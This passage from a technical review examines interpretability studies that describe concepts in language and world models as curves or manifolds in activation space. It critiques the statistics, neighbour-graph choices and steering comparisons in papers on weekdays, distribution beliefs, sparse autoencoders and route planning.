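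As the activation moved along the curve, the most probable answer changed steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. When the activation moved along a straight line between the same averages, probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In some tasks, near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens became more probable than any single value of the concept.

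To measure the difference, they also fitted a curve through the model's average output distributions for each answer. They compared distances along the two curves and measured how far the outputs deviated from the output curve during steering. The table gives the results for four concepts. A smaller deviation means the outputs were more like those the model produces without intervention.

| Concept | Correlation with output distances: along the curve / straight | Total deviation: curve steering / straight steering |
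|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order of the values, so distance along either curve has to grow with the number of steps between two values. Even if the step lengths between the 91 ages were random and independent on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half the mean, the correlation would be about 0.98.

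The steering results are stronger evidence, because the outputs could have strayed just as far on both routes. However, the two methods differed in more than their route. Straight steering replaced the entire activation, whereas curve steering kept whatever lay outside the 64 directions, including information about the prompt, which may explain some of its advantage. The deviations are also sums over 50 points, so the outputs on a straight weekday path are on average only about 0.02 from the output curve, corresponding to an overlap of 98%. For ages, the overlap is about 76% on the straight path and 90% on the curve.

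Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, picking 20 output distributions along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The gap was similar for months and letters and smaller for ages (0.47 against 0.24). The search covered only smooth paths within 32 of the 64 directions, so it could not have found a very different route elsewhere in activation space.

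Another experiment extended the method from curves to surfaces. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the 25 points of a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model the list of words visited by a random walk over the grid. The activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position along that axis and hardly changed it along the other. Ordinary word statistics cannot explain this layout, because the words had no such relation before the prompt.

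### Between the weekdays

The curve in these experiments is smooth because it is a spline, which can join any seven points. The averages it joins contain no information about the space between them, and they hide how individual activations spread around each mean. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested whether the parts of the curve between weekdays have any meaning in the model.

They fitted the same kind of ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. In sentences such as "On Tuesday, she missed her train," they moved the weekday token's activation around the ring at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed rapidly in between. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, consistent with the results of Wurgaft and colleagues.

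They also measured how much a tiny change to the activation at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work suggests that this sensitivity is low around activations that occur naturally and high elsewhere. Around the ring, the sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The pattern also appeared with the prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, though its strength varied. Excluding the names of weekdays from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

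Positions between weekdays on the ring do not seem to represent time of day. Engels and colleagues reported that early hours shift a day's representation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift with explicit clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the ring. Steering along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas steering in the direction that separates late from early hours changed it by one to two hours.

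Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations that filled the gaps either. Those activations varied mainly along the spokes. Gupta and colleagues also examined nearly 50,000 excerpts from web text that end in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Changing the context moved all seven clusters together, without rotating them.

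These results support seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring, at least for weekdays that appear in the text. At layer 2, the activation of the word "Tuesday" is probably still close to its fixed embedding, so clusters are less surprising than they would be for a day the model has to calculate. Weekdays are also a poor test of continuity because no day exists between Tuesday and Wednesday. A concept with intermediate values would be a better test.

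### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its activations must therefore carry estimates of the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, the activations traced another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Several other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

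Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. They first added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean to 500 but also made the output distribution much wider, which a check of the mean alone would miss. Moving along a spline through the average activations instead kept the standard deviation close to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 would also have a mean of 500, but a standard deviation of 224.

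The model can also produce a wide output distribution without steering. In another experiment, the mean of the input switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its output distribution became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model's activations therefore left the curve that represents a standard deviation of 100 as they moved from one mean to the other. Straight steering also leaves the curve the researchers wanted to follow, but it may pass near activations that occur naturally when the evidence changes.

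Goodfire researchers produced both this study and the one on manifold steering, but an independent reproduction found the same curves and the same contrast between straight and curved steering. Sarfati and colleagues had also trained linear classifiers to recognize each mean, and reported that interpolating between them closely predicted the classifier for a mean in between. The reproduction found much weaker agreement, even with the original code. It also found that a reported drop in the dimension of the classifiers' directions at the last layer came at least partly from the training method.

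The evidence for continuity is better here than for weekdays, since a mean of 325 is as meaningful as one of 300. But the curve is still a spline through a few averages. One could test it directly by leaving out the average for one mean, fitting the curve to the rest, and measuring how far the omitted average lies from the curve.

### The mountain car

Wurgaft and colleagues also used a simulated world, mountain car, in which the concept is the car's physical position. In this standard test problem, the car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The researchers trained a network to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and the driver's action. An encoder first turns each frame into 64 numbers. The encoder's activations for different car positions lay along a curve, with nearby positions close together.

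The curve folds back on itself, so the activations for the car at the left wall (position −1.2) are close to those for the car near the goal (position 0.4), although these positions are at opposite ends of the track. Straight-line distance between activations is therefore a very poor guide to the difference in position. A neighbour graph could easily join the two ends with a shortcut edge, as on the C-shaped curve with a narrow opening.

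The researchers moved the activation from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it became blurred or appeared in ambiguous places, then jumped to the end position. Goodfire describes large "voids" in activation space where the predicted picture becomes garbled. Other straight paths crossed a different part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position that part represents.

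The paper also reports that distance in output space has a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve and 0.06 with straight-line distance. These correlations add little to the evidence from the predicted frames, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for each position from the encoder's activations, not from the frames, so both sides of the comparison come from the same 64 numbers. The frames are independent evidence, and they show clearly that leaving the curve can break the model's output.

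### From single concepts to whole activations

A frame of mountain car varies in only one respect, the car's position, so the encoder's activations as a whole lie near one curve. Text varies in many respects at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, analyse a model in which an activation is a sum of points from several concept manifolds:

activation = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

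Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, the function fᵢ places it in activation space, and the sum includes only the few concepts present in the input. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a tractable case and do not assert that real networks follow it. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

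Even if all the concept manifolds are smooth, their sum need not be a single manifold. For example, the values of two concepts might lie on circles of radius 1 in separate planes. If both concepts are always present, the sums form a doughnut surface, a smooth manifold of dimension 2. If either can be absent, the sums also include a circle for each concept alone and a point for inputs with neither. These four pieces are at least 1 apart, so they form a union of separate manifolds with dimensions 0, 1, 1 and 2.

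The pieces can also touch. Suppose each concept can fade gradually, so that its circle shrinks to a point and its possible activations fill a disc. If at most one of the two concepts can be present at a time, the possible activations form two discs that share only their centre. The union of the discs is singular at that point, although each disc is smooth there.

If 20 of 1,000 concepts are present at a time and each has a one-dimensional manifold, there are more than 10⁴¹ possible combinations, each with its own 20-dimensional piece. An activation's nearest neighbours in the full space then reveal little about any single concept. If the 20 manifolds are circles of radius 1 in separate planes, changing one concept can alter the squared distance between two activations by at most 4, while random differences in the other 19 contribute 38 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. Projecting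 the activations onto one concept's plane removes this interference. Researchers achieve roughly the same effect by varying one concept in a fixed sentence.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks store separate factors in separate subspaces. They trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated in parallel. The networks received only the combined tokens, with no sign that each had five parts. Tracking every combination of the hidden states would take 242 dimensions, whereas tracking each process separately would take ten, two per process.

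After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The predicted number was 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training, at higher noise levels.

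This result supports describing activations as sums, but it doesn't show that every part of the sum is smooth. In earlier work, networks trained on each of these processes alone produced fractal patterns, which are rough at every scale. Activations can form such patterns within a flat ten-dimensional subspace without filling it or forming a smooth manifold. The result therefore supports the weakest form of the manifold hypothesis, which says only that activations are low-dimensional.

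Adding shifts along separate curves does not always predict the combined activation. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a shift along the mean curve to a shift along the standard deviation curve. The predictions did not match the actual average activations, and in the reproduction the errors were largest far from the point where the two curves cross. The two estimates seem to share one curved surface, whose shape cannot be determined from the two curves alone.

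The choice of concepts also limits these results. Researchers chose days, months, ages and positions partly because they have a natural order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts such as refusal, flattery or persuasion may need several shapes at once, or a different kind of object. We can't infer from success with ordered concepts what share of a layer's activity has a similar form.

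### Curves as combinations of directions

Supporters of the linear representation hypothesis can accept the circles without giving up much. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, every point on a circle of radius 1 has the form

cos θ · u + sin θ · v

This is a weighted sum of two directions. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. They reject only the claim that every concept has a single direction.

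They also propose a test for whether a concept with several dimensions can be split into simpler ones. A concept counts as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, while dog breeds, with one direction per breed, might never be active together. The coordinates of a circle meet neither condition, because both are usually active and each limits the other through cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. In GPT-2, the days of the week scored as harder to split than typical groups of dictionary directions.

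However, the test does not show that the ring is continuous, because seven separate points on a circle constrain each other's coordinates in much the same way as a continuous ring does. It supports only a shared two-dimensional plane. The plane alone is an incomplete description, because it includes the centre of the circle, which represents no weekday. A straight path between opposite days passes through that centre, so steering with two directions works only if their amounts change together to follow the circle.

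### Fragments of curves in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding directions, so their treatment of curves matters in practice. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions represents every point on the curve, like a set of coordinates.
- In shattering, different directions cover different stretches of the curve and rarely occur together.
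- In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

They first trained autoencoders on sums of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Swiss rolls. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four directions per data point. With fewer directions they shattered the shapes, and with more they diluted them.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where dilution was typical. For each concept, adding directions kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Many of the directions that represented years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a temperature curve with one direction labelled as cold weather at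 one end and another labelled as extreme heat at the other.

Automatic labels for an autoencoder's directions can hide what a curve represents. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split this curve into 23 directions, and none of their labels was about rhyme. The labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the boundaries between XML tags.

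Bhalla and colleagues recovered some shapes by grouping directions that tend to occur together or to exclude each other. Without labelled examples, this method found curves or surfaces for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. These results reduce the worry that researchers find curves only where they already expect them. But the method is designed to find such shapes, so its successes do not show how common they are. Bhalla and colleagues also call this kind of recovery unreliable.

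Curvature may also limit how well any sparse autoencoder can work. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared 844 autoencoders across all the layers of two Gemma 2 models. They described the error L of a dictionary with n directions by

L = A · n^(−α) + B

where α sets how quickly a larger dictionary reduces the error and B is the error that remains however large it gets. On 150 synthetic manifolds, intrinsic dimension mainly determined the rate of improvement and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest size tested. The autoencoders rebuilt exactly flat shapes almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, estimates of dimension and curvature predicted the rate for held-out layers better than depth in the network did.

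This does not establish that the layers are smooth, because Zaher and colleagues measure curvature by how far neighbouring activations depart from a flat fit, and activations near a crossing between two flat pieces also depart from a flat fit. Their dimension estimates come from TwoNN, so they depend on scale and on the mix of inputs.

For weekdays, splitting the curve may not be a mistake. Bhalla and colleagues found directions that each respond to one day and interpreted them as fragments of a continuous shape. But if Gupta and colleagues are right that the model has seven separate states, one direction per day is a reasonable description of them, though it leaves out their circular order.

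## Studies that measure neighbours and paths in activation space

Researchers can draw a curve through the activations for weekdays or ages because they know the order of the values in advance. For most activations nobody knows the order or the shape, so researchers use neighbour lists and graph distances instead. How reliable the findings are depends largely on k, the number of neighbours listed for each point, and on how researchers treat pairs of points that no path connects.

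### Pairs without a route

Suppose a neighbour graph splits into two disconnected pieces, with 60% of the points in one and 40% in the other. A random pair has one point in each piece with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, so about 48% of pairs have no finite graph distance. A program that averages graph distances has to handle these pairs somehow, and each of the usual choices changes what the average means.

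| Treatment | Pairs in the average | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out infinite distances | 52% | Distances within the pieces, with 69% of the weight on the larger one |
| Keep only the largest piece | 36% | Distances within that piece |
| Add an edge across the gap | 100% | Distances within the pieces, plus an invented crossing for 48% of pairs |

If the average distance is 4 within the larger piece and 1 within the smaller, the overall average is 3.1 when the infinite distances between pieces are left out. If a single stray edge joins the pieces in the next layer, and paths across it are typically 10 long, the average rises to 6.4. Someone comparing the two layers would conclude that distances had doubled, although nothing inside either piece had changed.

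### Planning a route between two rooms

The clearest success for graph distances comes from world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied one called LeWM, which encodes each image as an activation of 192 numbers. To reach a goal, a planner tries hundreds of action sequences inside the model and favours those whose predicted final activation is closest to that of the goal image. In the TwoRoom task, a dot must move from one room to another through a doorway. For one goal, straight-line distance between activations had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the real path for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole floor. The planner got stuck in places that were close to the goal by straight-line distance between activations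 but far from it along the real path.

You and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance with a graph distance and left the model unchanged. They built a mutual neighbour graph from the activations of 5,000 random training images, with k = 15 and Euclidean distance. If the graph came out in pieces, they added the shortest possible edges between pieces until only one remained. The distance from a predicted activation q to the goal g is then the smallest value of

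|q − vᵢ| + (graph distance from vᵢ to vⱼ) + |vⱼ − g|

where vᵢ is one of the four graph points nearest to q and vⱼ one of the four nearest to g. If q and g lie in each other's immediate neighbourhood, the method uses the straight-line distance instead.

With the goal 75 steps away, the success rate in TwoRoom rose from 27% to 95%. For a two-jointed arm with the goal 100 steps away, it rose from 81% to 100%. Two tasks that involve moving an object improved less, from 35% to 51% and from 13% to 28%. A graph might also help simply by penalising predictions that stray far from real data. To test this, the researchers kept the same graph points but measured straight-line distances between them, and success in TwoRoom was only 41%.

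They also varied k and the number of points. The table gives success rates for one set of 100 TwoRoom problems with the goal 75 steps away.

| Graph | Success rate | Edges through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (straight-line distance) | 24% | – |
| 5,000 points, k = 5 | 96% | none |
| 5,000 points, k = 10 | 98% | none |
| 5,000 points, k = 15 | 96% | none |
| 5,000 points, k = 30 | 69% | some |
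| 5,000 points, k = 60 | 45% | some |
| 2,500 points, k = 15 | 73% | one |
| 625 points, k = 15 | 57% | some |

As the theory of neighbour graphs predicts, both larger k and sparser sampling led to shortcuts through the wall. You et al. caution that removing points also changes the graph in other ways. A retrained copy of the model gives cleaner evidence. One of its graphs had two edges through the wall, and the planner solved only 16% of the 33 problems whose shortest route used those edges, compared with 96% of the other 67. On the other three tasks, changing k made little difference.

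This evidence is unusually strong because reaching the goal is a result independent of the graph. You and colleagues take it as support for the manifold hypothesis. It supports a low-dimensional set on which distances along the data matter, but it does not establish that the set is smooth, because graph distances also work on sets with corners and junctions. The set for the object tasks may well contain a junction. A gripper and a loose cube move independently, but once the gripper holds the cube they move together, so fewer coordinates are needed to describe them. The researchers suggest that contact explains the weaker results on these tasks, because states that look alike can respond very differently to the same action.

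The paper does not report how many edges had to be added between pieces. In TwoRoom, every position is reachable from every other, so the correct distance between any two positions is always finite. On data with separate pieces, the same rule would add paths that do not exist in the data.

### Whether routes stay inside a class

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Tětková and colleagues adapted this idea to curved data in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2025). They connect each activation to its 10 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, then sample pairs of points that the model assigns to the same class. A pair's score is the share of intermediate points on the shortest route between them that also belong to that class. If the route between two elephants passes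 through one elephant and one zebra, the score is 0.5.

In a workshop version of the paper, Tětková and colleagues (2024) report approximately convex classes in networks for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) generally made the classes more convex. In *Peeking inside AI brains* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' university, Jensen reports that the more convex the regions are after pretraining, the better the model learns a specialist task.

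The numbers behind that last claim are modest. According to the supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, the correlation between a class's convexity before fine-tuning and its accuracy afterwards was 0.265 across 1,000 ImageNet classes, so convexity accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. A straight line through the class scores explains 27% of the variation when all five kinds of data are combined. When each kind is fitted separately, the line explains between 69% (human activity) and less than 1% (audio).

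The supplement also reports that two measures of how strongly hubs dominate the neighbour lists were generally low, and that convexity had almost no correlation with three estimates of intrinsic dimension (between −0.07 and 0.09), so the score is not just another measure of dimension. There is no comparison with other values of k.

How the score treats missing routes matters more. If a class forms two equal clusters, each containing no points from other classes, and no route connects them, half of its pairs of points have no route. Leaving those pairs out gives a perfect score of 1, while counting them as zero gives 0.5. Neither the step-by-step description of the score nor the supplement gives a rule for such pairs. One worked example in the supplement describes a score of 1 as proof that a class is fully connected, which is correct only if missing routes lower the score.

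Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the same score correlates with how well vision transformers match human behaviour on a similarity task. Their formal definition requires a shortest path inside the class between every two members, so a split class is not convex. Their averaged score, again with k = 10, requires the same decision as the original about how to treat pairs with no path between them.

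### A manifold assumed from the start

Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, assumes that sentence embeddings, each a single activation for a whole sentence, lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Zhao wrote short sentences expressing seven states, or tiers, from "Collapse" to "Unity", and embedded them with four models. All embeddings have length 1. Zhao then built graphs that join each embedding to its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, with k = 10, 15, 20 and 30. Every graph was connected, so there was a path between every pair of embeddings. Zhao reports most results for all four values of k.

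The tiers do form groups. In the model BGE with k = 30, 44% of edges join sentences from the same tier, whereas shuffled labels would give about 14% if the tiers were equal in size. The claims about paths are weaker. Zhao finds that graph distances are longer than straight-line distances and interprets this as non-Euclidean structure. But the average ratio for BGE falls from 2.36 at k = 10 to 2.12, 1.97 and finally 1.82 at k = 30, without levelling off. The ratio would also exceed 1 and fall as k grows in a high-dimensional cloud without any curved shape, because all distances there are nearly equal and the ratio is roughly the number of edges in a route.

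Zhao also measures the fraction of points on the shortest route between two sentences of the same tier that belong to that tier. At k = 30, the averages for BGE run from 0.78 to 0.95. The formula as written counts the two ends of the route, which always belong to the tier, so with seven equal tiers and shuffled labels, a route with one point in between would average 0.71 and a route with two would average 0.57. The share of routes that stay entirely inside the tier is more informative. For BGE, it is 84% for "Unity" but only 35% for "Growth".

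In a further test, a walk starts at a low tier and always moves to the most similar sentence it has not yet visited, until it reaches "Unity". All the walks reached "Unity", and 98.5% of those in BGE passed through the middle tier "Activation". Zhao concludes that the middle tiers form a corridor. However, the walks took 48.5 steps on average, and a walk that chose 48 sentences at random from the six lower tiers would almost always include "Activation". The results were identical for k = 15 and k = 30, but this is a weak check, because k makes no difference unless the walk has already visited all 15 nearest neighbours of its current sentence.

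### Distance to the nearest neighbours

In *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score activations using neighbours but not paths. They study models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Several methods reduce such errors by shifting the model's output away from what it would predict from the text alone. The researchers argue that these shifts can push final-layer activations off the manifold. To measure this, they compute the average Euclidean distance from an activation to its k nearest neighbours in a bank of normal activations. They flag the activation if this distance exceeds a threshold that only a small share of normal activations exceed.

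The table gives the number of flagged activations out of 3,000 in the model LLaVA v1.5 7B. α sets the strength of the shift, and MGAP is the researchers' own method. The last column gives accuracy on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture.

| Method | Flagged, α = 0.25 | Flagged, α = 1 | POPE accuracy: random / popular / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 150 (α = 0) | – | 88.9% / 86.2% / 80.2% |
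| VCD | 515 | 3,000 | 87.6% / 84.2% / 78.6% |
| ICD | 416 | 1,887 | 89.5% / 87.5% / 82.7% |
| HalTrapper | 2,098 | 2,989 | 88.7% / 85.4% / 80.3% |
| MGAP | 76 | 402 | 90.6% / 88.1% / 84.6% |

Zhuang and colleagues do not state k, and their sensitivity tests vary a different parameter, K, which is the number of directions that MGAP adjusts. The score uses no routes, so unconnected pairs are not a problem, but it also cannot detect a gap. It measures how sparse an activation's surroundings are, not its distance from a manifold, so an activation halfway between two nearby clusters may pass and a normal but rare one may fail.

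The comparison between methods also depends on how far each one moves an activation. MGAP removes part of the activation's projection onto a chosen subspace. If the projection is c times as long as the activation, the formula moves the activation by at most α · c(1 − c) times its length, which is never more than α/4 times its length. VCD moves it by α times the difference between two activations, with no such limit. MGAP may therefore trigger fewer flags partly because it takes smaller steps. Comparing the methods at equal step length would test this.

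The flags also do not track accuracy closely. HalTrapper produces four times as many flags as VCD at α = 0.25, but it is more accurate on all three parts of POPE. This comparison is not decisive, because the accuracy tests used each method's recommended settings rather than a common α, but it gives little support to the idea that leaving the manifold causes the errors.

### Overlap between neighbour lists

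Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested whether words that are neighbours in a model's activations are also neighbours in its behaviour. Eight language models gave associations for 5,000 common nouns in two ways. In forced choice, they picked the two words out of 16 that were most related to a given noun, and in free association they named five words of their own. Nouns with similar responses counted as neighbours in behaviour. To find neighbours in the activations, the researchers subtracted the average activation at each layer and then compared the nouns by cosine similarity.

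They compared lists at six values of k from 5 to 200. The overlap between activations and forced choice rose from 20% at k = 5 to 29% at k = 200, whereas the overlap with free association was highest at k = 5, at 18%. The overlap with a consensus of the other seven models was much higher, rising from 51% to 56%.

Two random lists of k words would share k/4,999 of their entries on average, which is 0.1% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 200. The forced-choice overlap is about 200 times the chance level for short lists but only seven times for long ones. At both lengths, neighbour lists contain information about behaviour. Hubs could account for part of the overlap, because a word that appears on most lists in both spaces produces matches unrelated to the particular noun. Comparing one noun's list in the activations with a different noun's list in behaviour would show how large this effect is.

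Neighbour lists can match without a manifold, and Schiekiera and colleagues do not claim that one exists. The lists contain no paths, so the measure remains well defined even when there are gaps between groups of words.

### Comparing candidate shapes

A different approach avoids choosing k and tests several shapes instead of assuming one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start with labels such as dates and state what the distance d between any two labels would be under each hypothesis. On a line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible, but on a circle they are neighbours. The seven candidates are a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and equidistant clusters. For each candidate, the method finds the linear map W from activations x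 to three dimensions that minimises

Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

where yᵢ is the label of activation xᵢ. It then measures on held-out activations how far the mapped distances are from the predicted ones. This error is called the stress S, and the researchers report −log S, so higher values mean a better fit.

The best-fitting shape depended on the question. Dates formed a circle in most of the models when the question was which of three people did something first in the year. The same dates formed clusters when the question was who was born in spring. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best, although Tiblias and colleagues note that their labels were spaced logarithmically. As expected, randomizing the labels lowered the score. For durations in Llama 3.2 3B, the ordinary line's score fell from 2.17 to 0.47.

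This makes it possible for a hypothesis to fail, which cannot happen in a study that assumes a manifold. But the scores are often close, as the researchers acknowledge. For the locations of cities in the same model, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next best shape 2.12. The researchers break ties by resampling the data 500 times and testing the ranks for significance. More resamples make a small difference look more significant without adding any data, so these tests are a poor measure of how decisively one shape wins.

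The best of the seven candidate shapes may also be wrong. As in the test that Engels and colleagues used, seven separate weekday clusters in a ring would pass for a continuous circle. Adding noise to the subspaces that the method found reduced accuracy, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses these subspaces, but not that it uses their shape. Moving activations along the curve, as in manifold steering, tests the use of shape more directly.

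### Checks for neighbour and path results

A study that uses a neighbour graph should report the number of pieces and their sizes at several values of k, before adding any edges across gaps. A 60/40 split that persists as k grows is itself a finding. The main result should also hold over a range of k, as the TwoRoom success rate did from 5 to 15. Zhao reports no such range for the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance.

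If the graph remains in pieces, a study needs to report a result for each piece. Graph convexity, for instance, could be reported as both the share of same-class pairs that have a route and the average score among those pairs. The class with two pure clusters would get 50% and 1, which together describe it fully, while a single score of 1 or 0.5 would not.

Repeating the analysis with both the mutual and the one-sided rule shows whether most routes pass through hubs or one dense region. When You et al. did this, the longest edge in TwoRoom spanned 47 pixels of real path under the one-sided rule and 29 under the mutual rule, but the success rate barely changed (94% against 96%). If the two rules give different results, removing the points that appear on the most neighbour lists and measuring again can show whether hubs are responsible.

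The choice of distance also needs checking. The supplement on graph convexity proves that rotating all activations, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged. The proof does not cover differences in length between activations, which can give different nearest neighbours under Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. For example, of the points (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the nearer to (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.6) by Euclidean distance but (3, 0) by cosine similarity.

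A single coordinate can also dominate the distances between activations. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that coordinate accounts for 71% of the average squared distance, so it mostly determines which activations are neighbours. A coordinate that is large but constant has no effect on Euclidean distance, but it pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average activation to avoid this kind of distortion. A result is more credible if it still holds after scaling all activations to length 1 and, separately, after scaling all coordinates to equal variance.

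Finally, researchers need to compare a result with data that lack the structure in question. Shuffling the labels tests whether classes or tiers are related to the graph, and would give the true chance level for Zhao's routes, including the effect of counting both ends. But shuffling leaves the graph unchanged, so it can't test claims about distances or pieces. To test those, researchers can draw points from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariances as the activations, as Ansuini and colleagues did for dimension estimates, and build a graph from them with the same k. Zhao's ratio of 1.82 would be evidence of a curved shape only if the Gaussian points gave a clearly lower ratio.
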